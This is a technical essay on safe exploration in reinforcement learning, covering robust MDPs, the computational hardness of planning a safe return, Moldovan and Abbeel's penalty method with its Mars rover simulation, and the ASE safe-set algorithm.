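In general, the agent sorts the states by value. To find the worst distribution, it adds half the radius to the probability of the lowest-valued state, up to a maximum of 1. It subtracts the same amount from the highest-valued state, moving to the next highest if that probability reaches 0. To find the best distribution, it does the reverse. With a radius of 0.5 in the example, the optimistic agent moves 0.25 to the highest-valued state, taking 0.1 from the lowest and 0.15 from the middle one. This gives (0.95, 0.05, 0) and an expected value of 0.975.

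The method is exact because moving probability between two states changes the expected value in proportion to the difference between their values, and the agent always chooses the pair with the largest difference still available.

It also takes little computation, because all state-action pairs use the same state values, which the agent has to sort only once per round. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, a round takes about 4 million multiplications, as in ordinary value iteration, and the sort adds roughly 10,000 comparisons. All 1,220 rounds take about 5 billion multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in seconds.

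For the skier with ten clean trips, the worst distribution for the unmarked run ends in the valley 49% of the time. The best distribution returns to the summit 49% of the time, because the L1 bound allows any state as an outcome and the summit has the highest value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always taking the unmarked run is worth about 2 points in the worst model and 66 in the best. The groomed run is worth 25.1 if the skier knows where it leads, so an optimistic skier, unlike a pessimistic one, takes the unmarked run.

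### How pessimism compounds

The pessimistic loss on a single step may look harmless, but the worst model can repeat it at every step. Suppose a policy has never led to a trap, and the agent can't rule out the trap as an outcome of any action. For a radius $\epsilon$, the worst model sends the agent there with probability $\epsilon/2$ each time, so the guaranteed chance of surviving $H$ steps is

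$$\Big(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)^{H} .$$

A radius of 0.01 guarantees 99.5% survival on one step but only about 0.7% over 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the agent needs a radius of about 0.00002. With 10 states and $\delta_T = 10^{-6}$, that takes about 100 billion samples per pair, compared with 415,000 for a radius of 0.01. The radius must shrink in proportion to $1/H$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of samples needed.

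Discounting makes this loss look smaller. If the agent earns one point per step outside the trap and the radius is 0.01, the guaranteed value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 67 out of a possible 100. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it is 167 out of 1,000.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attribute much of this caution to rectangular sets. A rectangular set is like a cube whose corners represent models in which every estimate is badly wrong at once. They consider such models very unlikely and prefer a sphere, which limits the total error. In ten dimensions, a sphere fills 0.25% of the cube around it.

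But a limit on the total error helps only if the agent spreads its risk over many actions. If the L1 errors of all pairs sum to at most 0.01, an agent that takes 1,000 different actions once each has at least a 99.5% chance of surviving. If it instead takes the same action 1,000 times, it is guaranteed only a 0.7% chance, because the entire error may belong to that action.

Knowing the supports removes the loss in both cases, because the worst model can't assign probability to a trap that is not a possible outcome. For example, suppose the agent knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.05. Under the rule that Roderick and colleagues use for unseen outcomes, a radius of 0.01 is small enough to exclude the trap, so the same samples that guaranteed 0.7% survival now guarantee 100% if the bounds hold. The worst model can then only slow the agent down or lower its rewards.

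### Linked unknowns and the use of memory

Independent bounds can also discard useful knowledge. Suppose a skier knows that one of two runs from a summit leads to a café and the other to an empty hut, but not which is which. Lifts return to the summit from both places, and the ride up from the café earns one point. This is essentially Grand-Clément's example, with two possible models.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a skier without memory does best by tossing a coin at the summit every time, which guarantees 2.4 points. A skier with memory can guarantee 4.3 points by tossing a coin once, seeing where the run ends, and going to the café from then on. If the skier instead keeps separate bounds on the two runs, the model set also includes a model in which both lead to the hut, and the guaranteed value is zero.

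The benefit of memory disappears if the model set also contains every mixture of the two models. In the even mixture, either run ends at the café half the time, whatever happened before, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.4 points. An L1 ball contains all such mixtures of its members. Grand-Clément proves that, with independent bounds of this kind, there is always a policy without memory or randomness that does at least as well in the worst case as any other policy.

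A purely pessimistic agent therefore has no reason to gather information. New samples may well tighten its bounds and improve its later plans, but its current plan assigns no guaranteed value to that improvement. An agent needs some other motive to explore, such as optimism.

Linked unknowns can also make the best plan depend on where the agent starts. Suppose the same unknown probability affects two states, and the value that is worst for the agent in one is best in the other. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent that knows it will start in the second state should always take a particular action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half of the time. The agent benefits from this because no single value of the probability is worst for it in both states. With independent bounds, one policy is best for every starting state.

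### Why evaluating a policy can be hard

Planning for the worst model in a set is called solving a *robust MDP*. According to *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024), Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the best policy may need memory if the model set can have any form. They also showed that computing the worst-case value of a single fixed policy can be strongly NP-hard, meaning it is hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small.

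Grand-Clément gives a short proof of NP-hardness, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route along a network's one-way links can visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Each point becomes a state with only one action, and only the starting state gives a reward. The model set contains every set of transition probabilities that follows the links and in which the probabilities of entering any given state add up to 1.

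Under the worst model, the agent stays away from the starting state for as long as possible. The extra condition limits the average time between visits to at most $n$, the number of states. The agent's value is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, with equality only if the agent returns after exactly $n$ steps every time. This requires a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every state once before returning to the start. With ten states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case value is 1.54 if such a cycle exists and higher if none does. A fast algorithm for computing the worst-case value could therefore be used to solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

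The condition on entering probabilities links the states. Without it, the set would be rectangular and the problem would be easy. Optimistic planning can also be hard in the same example. If the starting point has a penalty instead of a reward, the *best* model is the one that follows a complete tour.

### Partial independence

Two kinds of model set allow some links without making planning intractable. An *s-rectangular* set may link the actions within a state but not different states. For example, the wind at a summit may affect every run that starts there. The pessimistic equation becomes

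$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \ \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(s' \mid a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_s$ contains the distributions for all actions in that state. The agent may have to randomise, as the skier did between the café and the hut, because the worst model for one action may be the best for another.

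If the set contains all mixtures of its members, value iteration converges at the same rate as before, but each round now requires solving a small game between the agent and its opponent in every state. The best policy can have irrational probabilities, which a program that uses ordinary fractions can only approximate. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one of the actions with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 73%.

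An *r-rectangular* set links different states through $r$ shared factors:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s') .$$

The agent knows the weights $u_i(s,a)$ but not the distributions $w_i$, which can vary independently. For instance, each ski run at a resort may be a known mixture of ice and powder. Each surface has an unknown distribution over where skiers end up, and that distribution is the same on every run.

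Planning still takes polynomial time if rewards depend only on the current state and action. The opponent can then choose one distribution for ice that is worst on every run, whatever values the states have. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that a policy's worst-case value doesn't change if the agent replaces the uncertainty set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Shared factors therefore don't make a plan less pessimistic once the bounds are fixed. They should still help the agent learn, because trips down different runs provide evidence about the same distributions.

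The result fails if rewards also depend on the next state. Grand-Clément proves, with an argument he credits to ChatGPT, that computing the worst-case value of a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor. With one factor, the next state has the same distribution $p$ wherever the agent is, so after the first step, the probability that the agent is in state $i$ and then moves to state $j$ is $p_i p_j$. In the proof, the states are the nodes of a graph, and the reward for a move is 0 if an edge joins the two states and 1 otherwise, including when the agent stays in place.

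The worst $p$ spreads the probability evenly over the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. If the group has $k$ members, the agent receives an average reward of $1/k$ per step, since it is rewarded only when it stays in place. Computing the worst-case value is therefore at least as hard as finding the size of the largest such group, a well-known NP-hard problem. A designer can avoid this difficulty by attaching rewards and dangers to state-action pairs, as Roderick and colleagues do.

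### The limits of tractable planning

Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that a Bellman equation gives the right worst-case values for every choice of rewards only if the model set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. The equation minimises separately in each state, so the set must always contain one model that is worst in all states at once. They don't rule out planning with other sets by other methods.

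The main alternative is *projected subgradient descent*. The agent repeatedly finds the worst model for its current policy and slightly adjusts the policy's action probabilities to reduce the cost in that model. Several papers had claimed that this reaches a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of updates for a very broad class of model sets.

Kitamura and colleagues refute this using an example with three states, two actions and two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost, although a completely different policy has a cost of 0.1. An agent that starts with the first policy and takes small enough steps never gets far from it.

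They also prove that finding a near-optimal memoryless policy can be NP-hard when the model set is a finite list. The agent can easily evaluate a policy by checking it against each model on the list, so all the difficulty is in searching for a good one. The problem can be NP-hard even with independent transition probabilities if there is also a finite list of possible cost functions that link different states. Their example of this setting is robust planning with limits on expected cost. Value iteration always works for s-rectangular sets, but it is still unknown whether subgradient descent does.

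The difficulty of planning with a single limit on the total error is also unsettled. Kumar and colleagues argue that the general hardness proof doesn't apply to their spheres, because it needs many linear constraints and a sphere imposes only one limit. They call the problem "potentially tractable". Their argument supports no stronger claim, because a problem can be hard even if one hardness proof doesn't apply to it. Their approach divides the total error among the state-action pairs in every possible way. Each division gives a rectangular set in which evaluating a policy is easy, but the agent has to search through infinitely many divisions. To improve a policy, they rely on the general convergence claim that Kitamura and colleagues later refuted.

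The analysis also assumes that the error limit is small enough for every model in the sphere to have valid probabilities. This assumption fails if the agent estimates the probability of some outcome as zero, because any positive error limit then allows a negative probability. An exploring agent has many zero estimates, including those for dangerous outcomes it has never observed.

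## Why planning a safe return under correlated uncertainty is hard

Planning is easy when the uncertainty about each place is bounded independently, but then the agent can't learn anything about places it hasn't tried. To judge whether it could get back out of a valley before entering it, the agent needs correlated uncertainty, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's framework, so that evidence from one place also informs its beliefs about others.

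At the fork described earlier, a different turn leads home in each model. Suppose there is also a harmless slope next to home, where the agent slips on 50% of tries in the first model and 60% in the second. By a formula from Raskin and Sankur's *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), 921 tries on the slope are enough to identify the right model with at least 99% probability. The agent can then visit the fork with at least a 99% chance of getting home, instead of 50%. If it treated the slope and the two turns as separate unknowns, it would learn only about the slope from the same 921 tries.

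Correlated uncertainty makes planning a safe return hard because the agent can no longer check each move separately. The same unknown may affect whether two moves work, even if they are many steps apart.

### A logic puzzle on the way home

Theorem 1 of Moldovan and Abbeel states that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether an agent has any policy that is safe at a given level. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a trip. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or". Every statement is a variable or its negation, and the puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. For example, a formula with two clauses is

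$$(A \lor B \lor C) \ \land\ (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor C) .$$

The environment has a home state D, a distant state S, and two rows of three states between them, one row for each clause. Each state in a row is labeled with one of the clause's statements. From S, the agent can enter any state in the first row, then any state in the second, and then D. Moves out of D and S always succeed. A move out of a state in a row succeeds only if that state's statement is true, and otherwise the agent is stuck there. The agent believes that $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each independently true with probability 1/2.

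Suppose the agent goes from D to S and waits there until the recall. Its return policy has to pick one state from each row:

| States on the way home | The agent gets home if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, then $\lnot A$ | never | 0 |
| $A$, then $\lnot B$ | $A$ is true and $B$ is false | 1/4 |
| $C$, then $C$ | $C$ is true | 1/2 |

Each uncertain move on its own succeeds half of the time. If the moves were independent, each of the nine routes would succeed with probability 1/4, and the agent could choose any of them. Because the moves are linked, the agent has to avoid choices that contradict each other. When there are many clauses, contradictory choices may be in rows that are far apart.

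If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can pick a statement in every row that is true under that assignment, and this route gets it home at least when the assignment is the real one. If no assignment satisfies it, every route contains a contradiction and the agent never gets home. This happens, for example, when the formula contains all eight clauses that can be made from $A$, $B$, $C$ and their negations. A fast algorithm for deciding whether the agent has any chance of getting home would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

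The proof has a small gap because it lets the agent stay at home, which is perfectly safe, so a safe policy always exists. The proof therefore shows only that it is hard to check whether a given trip is safe. Removing the option of staying at home is enough to prove the theorem as stated.

All the difficulty is in finding a return policy. To evaluate a given policy, the agent can draw models from its belief, simulate the trip in each, and count how often it gets home. About 18,400 simulations are enough to estimate the return probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

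### How much the proof rules out

With $k$ variables, the proof distinguishes a return probability of zero from one that may be as small as $2^{-k}$, which is about one in a million for 20 variables. This distinction doesn't matter to a designer who requires a 90% chance of returning.

The same construction also works at higher safety levels. Suppose the outbound trip brings the agent straight back to D with probability 0.9 and leaves it in S otherwise. Its chance of getting home is exactly 0.9 if the formula has no solution, and at least $0.9 + 0.1 \times 2^{-k}$ if it has one. Distinguishing the two cases is still NP-hard, but the difference between their probabilities is now even smaller.

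The proof rules out any fast method that always gets within a fixed factor of the best return probability, because such a method would distinguish a probability of zero from any positive probability. A fast method with an error of at most 0.01 could still exist, and that would be accurate enough for most purposes.

It also relies on a belief over $2^k$ models, although $k$ coin tosses are enough to describe that belief. An agent with only a short list of possible models might avoid the difficulty.

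### Short lists of models

A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them is the real environment, and the agent needs a single policy that works in all of them. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies whether such a policy can reach a target with probability 1 in every model. If the target is home, this is the return problem at $p = 1$, and the agent's probabilities for the models don't matter as long as none is zero.

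With two models, a method by Raskin and Sankur solves the problem in polynomial time. It first finds the states from which, in each model, some plan is certain to get the agent home. The agent stays among those states and repeatedly chooses at random which model's return plan to follow. No mistake there is permanent, so the agent will eventually follow the right plan for long enough to get home.

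Van der Vegt and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the list is longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more. If the agent has to choose its actions without memory of the past, the problem is NP-complete.

Their proof also starts from a logic formula, but it uses one model per clause instead of one per assignment. The agent follows a path with one fork for each variable, where turning left makes the variable true and turning right makes it false. In each model, three of the turns lead home, and the others lead to the next fork or, at the last fork, to a trap. For the clause $A \lor B \lor C$, the turns that lead home are the left turns at the forks for $A$, $B$ and $C$. A plan is therefore certain to get the agent home in every model exactly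 when its turns give an assignment that satisfies every clause. To show PSPACE-hardness, the proof lets chance decide the turn at every second fork, so the agent must also react to what has happened so far.

This construction settles the question about approximation that Theorem 1 leaves open. If all the models are equally likely, the chance that a plan brings the agent home is the share of clauses it satisfies. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be satisfied completely from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a share 7/8 + ε of the clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether an agent can be certain of getting home or has at most an 88% chance. An agent that tosses a coin at every fork already gets home 87.5% of the time, so no fast method can reliably do noticeably better in the worst case.

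Even when a reliable way to return exists, the agent may need a lot of memory to follow it. In an example from van der Vegt and colleagues, there are $2n$ models in $n$ pairs. The agent first makes $n$ observations, each of which rules out one model of a pair. It can then guess the true model $n$ times, and a correct guess leads to the target. The agent always reaches the target if it guesses the $n$ remaining models, but it has to remember which ones they are. There are 1,024 possible sets of remaining models when the example has 20 models, and about $10^{15}$ when it has 100.

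The problem is still easier than planning with unknowns that change. Once an agent has ruled out a model from a fixed list, the model stays ruled out, and van der Vegt and colleagues use this to solve the problem piece by piece in polynomial memory (PSPACE). In a general partially observable MDP, where the agent can't see its full state, it may lose knowledge it once had. Deciding whether it can be certain to reach a target is then EXPTIME-complete, so every correct method takes exponential time in some cases. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) extends the PSPACE result to a much larger class of goals, for which the same question is undecidable in general partially observable MDPs.

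When $p < 1$, planning can be hard even with only two models. Raskin and Sankur consider an agent that must pass a row of gates, each marked with a whole number $v$. The agent has two actions at every gate. In the first model, one action always succeeds and the other succeeds with probability $1/v$. In the second model, the two are swapped. If the gates are marked 2, 3 and 6, the agent can pass them all with probability 1/6 in both models by taking one action at gates 2 and 3 and the other at gate 6, because $2 \times 3 = 6$. In general, a deterministic policy can achieve the same probability in both models only if the numbers split into two groups with the same product, and finding such a split is NP-hard.

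Raskin and Sankur claim the same for policies that may randomise, but this construction doesn't support that claim, because an agent that tosses a coin once to choose an action and then always takes it succeeds with probability above 1/2 in both models, whether or not the numbers split evenly. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that finding the best worst-case policy for two models is also NP-hard among randomised policies that don't remember the past.

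Approximation is possible if the list is short. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the best achievable probability under a belief to any chosen precision. The algorithm tracks the belief as the agent tries actions that behave differently in different models. After enough of these actions, it drops the models that have become very unlikely and solves the problem for the rest, until only one is left. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) approximates the probability by searching for a policy with limited memory. Håstad's theorem also applies to both approaches, so long lists remain hard.

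### Guarantees for most models

Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level averages over models, so a level of 0.98 can mean either that the agent is certain to get home in 98% of the models and certain to fail in the rest, or that it runs a 2% risk of failure in every model. The *percentile criterion* of Erick Delage and Shie Mannor distinguishes these cases. It selects the policy with the highest $y$ such that, under the agent's belief, the policy's true value is at least $y$ with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

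*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that this is NP-hard too, but efficient methods exist when the agent knows all transition probabilities and has a Gaussian belief about the rewards. For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor offer an approximation that becomes accurate as observations accumulate. Moldovan and Abbeel object that its guarantees are accurate only if little uncertainty about the transitions remains, and an agent deciding whether to enter new terrain rarely knows the transitions that well.

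Moldovan and Abbeel had found the same contrast between rewards and transitions in a 2011 workshop paper. They studied the general problem of maximising one expected total while keeping another above a limit, which is what a safe explorer has to do. They showed that this is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain, even if the rewards are known. If only the rewards are uncertain, the agent can replace them with their averages and solve a linear program, which standard software can do quickly. (Their list of results has "rewards" where it should have "transition probabilities", but the derivation that follows makes the meaning clear.) Their practical method also replaces the transition probabilities with averages, then corrects for the error.

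### One model and a penalty

Averaging the models without a correction is dangerous. In the earlier three-state example, the agent goes to B exactly when B is a dead end, but the average model does not capture this correlation.

Let $\bar P = E_\beta[P]$ be the average model, and let $V^P_\pi(s')$ be the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s'$ if $P$ is the true model. Moldovan and Abbeel show that the average model gives the right answer for $\pi$ if the agent adds to each reward the correction

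$$\sum_{s'} E_\beta\Big[\big(P(s,a,s') - \bar P(s,a,s')\big)\, V^P_\pi(s')\Big] .$$

This is the covariance between the probability of reaching a state and the value of being there. It is negative if the agent is more likely to reach the state in models where its value is lower.

The exact correction has little direct use because it depends on the policy the agent is trying to find. In 2011 Moldovan and Abbeel tried computing the correction for one policy, finding the best policy under that correction, and then repeating both steps. They report that this procedure can oscillate forever between arbitrarily bad policies unless each change is small.

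Theorem 2 avoids the circularity with a cruder correction. A probability of getting home always lies between 0 and 1. If a model makes a state more likely than average, the extra probability is worth at least 0, and if it makes a state less likely, the missing probability costs at most its full amount. The exact correction is therefore never below

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\ P(s,a,s') - \bar P(s,a,s')\big)\Big] .$$

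This penalty no longer depends on the policy. It is zero if the agent knows the transition probabilities of a pair, and otherwise equals minus half the expected L1 distance between the true distribution and the average one. For any policy, the value in the average model with this penalty is at most the policy's expected value under the belief, so a plan that meets the safety level there also meets it in the original problem. (The conference version of the theorem has "max" in place of "min", which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The algorithm printed in the same paper has it right.)

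In the three-state example, the penalty is $-0.5$ in every state. From B, the agent reaches A on half of its attempts in the average model, so it makes two attempts on average and accumulates a total penalty of $-1$. This cancels the reward for getting home, so the guaranteed probability is 0 instead of the false 100%.

Moldovan and Abbeel apply the theorem twice, which splits the problem into two steps:

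1. **The return problem.** The agent gets 1 for reaching home, where the trip ends, and pays the penalty $\sigma$ for every uncertain move before that. This is an ordinary MDP. Its solution gives a return policy and, for each state $s$, a guaranteed probability $v(s)$ of getting home.
2. **The exploration problem.** The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for new information, on the condition that

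$$E^{\gamma \bar P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big((1-\gamma)\, v(S_t) + \gamma\, \sigma(S_t,A_t)\big)\Big] \ \ge\ p .$$

The expectation is taken under the average model, in which the outbound trip continues with probability $\gamma$ at each step. The first term is the guaranteed chance of getting home, weighted by the chance that the recall comes at step $t$. The second term penalizes uncertainty about where the outbound trip leads. The resulting problem is a constrained MDP, which linear programming also solves efficiently.

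In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments, random choices in the resulting policy sometimes made the agent wander without learning much, so they had it take the safest action the policy allowed. After each action, the agent updated its belief and solved both problems again.

The algorithm also makes the agent's current position its new home at every step. If $p = 1$, this does no harm, because an agent that can always undo its last step can undo all of them. At lower levels, the risks can add up over many steps because the safety level applies to each new plan separately. For example, an agent that accepts an independent 2% risk on each of 100 steps has only a 13% chance of being able to return to its starting point.

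### How cautious the penalty is

Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate the penalty with a grid of squares whose heights are whole numbers from 1 to 5, all equally likely at first. The agent sees the heights of the squares next to it. It can drop any number of levels in one move but climb only one, so a single unknown height can affect up to sixteen moves, eight into the square and eight out of it.

In one of their grids, the agent could move east into a promising area. The way back leads over a square it has not seen, and one of the five possible heights would block it. The move is therefore safe with probability 0.8. A move that succeeds with an average probability of $q$, and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, has the penalty

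$$\sigma = -2q(1-q) ,$$

which is $-0.32$ for $q = 0.8$. In the average model the agent can try again after every failure, so it needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ tries on average and pays 0.4 in total. The guaranteed probability of getting home is 0.6, and the agent makes the move only if $p$ is 0.6 or lower.

The method thus doubles the chance of failure from 20% to 40%. It does so for every move of this kind, since the penalties for $1/q$ tries, at $2q(1-q)$ each, add up to $2(1-q)$. A penalty half as large would have been exact here. The excess comes from treating each outcome as if it had the worst possible value, although an agent that fails to climb is no worse off than before.

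The penalty method's guarantee is even looser when several moves depend on the same unknown. Suppose the way home has ten moves, and all of them work if one assumption is true, which the agent believes with 99% probability. The agent then gets home with probability 0.99. If each move instead had an independent 99% chance of working, the probability would be about 0.90. The penalty method guarantees only 0.80, because it subtracts 0.02 for each move and ignores that one success confirms the other nine.

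Theorem 2 can't do better, because $\sigma(s,a)$ depends only on the agent's uncertainty about that one state-action pair. Correlations in the agent's belief help it learn between plans, since seeing one height changes its beliefs about many moves. But they have no effect within a plan, which is why planning is fast.

### Exploring Mars

For their Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel used real height data and a grid of 50 by 100 squares, each 20 metres wide. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. It started with a rough map from satellite data and measured heights from a distance as it drove, less accurately the further away they were. The experimenters ran it for 15,000 steps at each safety level and measured how much its uncertainty about the map had fallen, in terms of entropy:

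| Safety level $p$ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |

The rover with the strictest safety constraint learned more than twice as much as the one without any. Once the unconstrained rover got stuck in its crater, it could observe little more for the rest of its 15,000 steps. The constrained rovers gave up some promising views but could keep driving. In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint also increased the share of squares that the agent explored.

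A lower safety level helped because it let the rover explore more of the terrain, and much of the extra danger was probably not real, given how much the penalty overestimates risk. But the entropy measure includes what a rover learned with no deduction for losing the rover, so the figures don't show that 0.70 would be a sensible level for a real mission. Level 1.0 was impossible because, under the rover's Gaussian belief about heights, there is always some probability that a slope is too steep.

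The computing times are from a 2012 Python program. At 5.86 seconds per step, the whole run takes about a day. That would hardly have delayed the rover the simulation was based on, which needed 16.6 minutes to cover 20 metres. Computing time matters more for a helicopter, which has to decide in a fraction of a second.

### Using the links first and forgetting them afterwards

An agent can also separate learning from planning completely. It first uses the links between state-action pairs to transfer evidence, for example through analogies, and obtains a confidence radius for each pair. Then it plans as if the pairs were independent. Roderick and colleagues take this approach with ASE. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) similarly approximates the NP-hard percentile problem with a rectangular model set.

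On the harmless slope, this separation loses nothing important, because the agent gathers its evidence before it plans. After 921 tries, it is almost sure which model is true, and it can record this as a tight bound on each of the two turns.

Separate bounds on each transition leave out everything the agent knows about which combinations are possible. Suppose a fallen rock blocks one of two corridors that lead home, and the agent doesn't know which. If it can turn round at the rock, it can always get home by trying one corridor and then the other. But separate bounds also allow for both corridors being blocked, so they can't guarantee any chance of getting home, as with the café and the hut. Van der Vegt and colleagues mention that models with separate intervals for each transition can't express obstacle positions.

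The agent also can't plan to learn on the way. Raskin and Sankur call guarantees based on independence overly pessimistic because these guarantees don't use what the agent observes as it moves. Replanning after each step recovers some of this information, but only if the agent takes the first step. In the corridor example, it never gets close enough to see the rock, because it avoids any place from which the corridors are the only way back.

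## Computing a set of actions known to be safe

Separate bounds on each transition can make an agent refuse a good way home, as with the two corridors, but they also make safety much easier to check. Roderick and colleagues look for state-action pairs that the agent can use forever without danger and without losing its way back to the initial safe set, rather than asking how likely a particular plan is to get it home. Which pairs qualify depends only on the supports. Once the agent knows them, it can treat the environment as a graph, with an arrow from each state-action pair to every state it may lead to, and find a safe set by following the arrows.

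This avoids the hard problem of the previous section, which was to find one return policy for all the possible models even though different moves worked in different models. ASE considers a state-action pair only when its confidence radius is so small that every model left in the model set gives it the same support. These models therefore share one graph, and a return policy that is certain to work in one is certain to work in all of them. The drawback is that the agent can't use any action whose support is still uncertain or take any risk, even when success is very likely.

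### How ASE grows its safe set

ASE begins with the initial safe set $Z_0$. Each time it updates its confidence bounds, it runs a procedure called Algorithm 2, which looks for pairs to add:

1. List as candidates all pairs outside the safe set that have a radius below $\tau/2$ and no negative reward. (Here $\tau$ is again the known minimum transition probability.)
2. Keep the candidates that the agent can reach from the safe set by following possible transitions.
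3. Of these, keep the ones that can return. Working backwards from the safe set, keep a pair if at least one of its possible next states is in the safe set or already has an action that this step has kept.
4. Remove any pair that may lead outside, meaning that one of its possible next states has no action left among the kept pairs or in the safe set. Repeat this step until it removes nothing more, since each removal may leave another pair without a safe continuation.
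5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining pairs as the new candidates. When a full pass removes nothing, add the remaining pairs to the safe set.

Suppose an agent lives in an environment with a home state $h$, two further states $b$ and $c$, and a trap where every action is dangerous:

- At $h$, "stay" keeps the agent at $h$, and "go" leads to $b$ with probability 0.8 and leaves it at $h$ otherwise.
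- At $b$, "back" leads to $h$ with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent at $b$ otherwise, while "on" always leads to $c$.
- At $c$, "stay" keeps the agent at $c$, and "back" leads to $b$ with probability 0.9 and to the trap with probability 0.1.

The initial safe set contains only "stay" at $h$. The other five pairs are all candidates because evidence from similar actions elsewhere has already made their radii small enough.

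| Candidate | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| "go" at $h$ | Kept | Kept |
| "back" at $b$ | Kept | Kept |
| "on" at $b$ | Kept | Removed, no way back from $c$ |
| "stay" at $c$ | Kept | Removed, no way back from $c$ |
| "back" at $c$ | Removed, may end in the trap | |

In the first pass, the agent can reach all five pairs and seems able to return from each, because "back" at $c$ may lead to $b$. Step 4 then removes "back" at $c$ because of the trap. It keeps "on" at $b$, since an agent that arrives in $c$ can still stay there.

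By the second pass, $c$ no longer has any connection to home. "Stay" at $c$ leads only to $c$, and no action there has qualified as returning, so the pass removes "stay". That leaves two pairs, "go" at $h$ and "back" at $b$. A third pass removes nothing, and ASE adds both pairs to the safe set.

One pass is not enough because step 4 can remove the action that made other pairs returnable. The four pairs left after the first pass, together with "stay" at $h$, form a safe set, so an agent that stopped after one pass would never come to harm. But it could enter $c$ and have to stay there forever, which makes $c$ a safe island.

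The steps would still have to be repeated if their order were changed. Suppose $b$ also had a shortcut that led to $h$ or $c$ with equal probability. If the procedure first removed the pairs that may lead outside, it would keep the shortcut, because "stay" is still available at $c$. The return test would then remove "stay" at $c$ but keep the shortcut, since it may lead to $h$. The shortcut could now lead to $c$, where no action remains, so the procedure would have to check for exits again.

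Because ASE starts with every candidate and then deletes, it can also add pairs that are safe only together. "Go" is safe only if the agent can use "back" at $b$, and the agent can use "back" only after taking "go". A procedure that added one pair at a time, and required the set to be closed and reachable after each addition, would add neither.

Roderick and colleagues prove that Algorithm 2 finishes in polynomial time. Every pass except the last removes at least one candidate, so there are at most $|S||A|+1$ passes. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and up to five possible next states per pair, an efficient graph search checks about 20,000 arrows in each of steps 2 to 4. Even if every pass removed only one pair, the whole computation would take about 240 million checks, which a desktop computer can do in seconds. ASE reruns the procedure after every update. If the confidence bounds hold, the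 result can change only when another pair's radius falls below $\tau/2$, so a program could skip the other runs.

### Why the set is safe and as large as possible

If all the confidence bounds hold, as the proofs assume, Algorithm 2 always produces a safe set. The argument is by induction. The initial set is safe by assumption. Each new state-action pair has no negative reward, the agent knows every state it can lead to, and step 4 checks that each of those states has an action in the enlarged set. The agent can therefore always continue without leaving the set.

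The enlarged set is also communicating, so the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it. Step 3 requires only *some* chance of returning from each state, but in a finite closed set, as in a whole communicating MDP, that is enough. After a failed attempt, the agent is still in the set and can keep trying until it arrives. An agent at $b$ fails to get home on one try in ten, so it fails three times in a row only once in 1,000. This argument depends on step 4, because without it a failed attempt could end in the trap.

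The published proof builds the return policy by changing a state's action whenever the procedure adds a pair for that state. If $b$ also had a "stay" action, the policy could stay at $b$ forever. The mistake is easy to fix by keeping the first action that the procedure finds for each state.

A procedure that never added anything to $Z_0$ would also satisfy these two claims, so Roderick and colleagues prove a third, about completeness. It applies to an untried action in a state that belongs to the safe set, when some policy is certain to bring the agent back afterwards. If every new pair the agent might use on the way has a radius below $\tau/2$ and no negative reward, Algorithm 2 adds the action and all those pairs.

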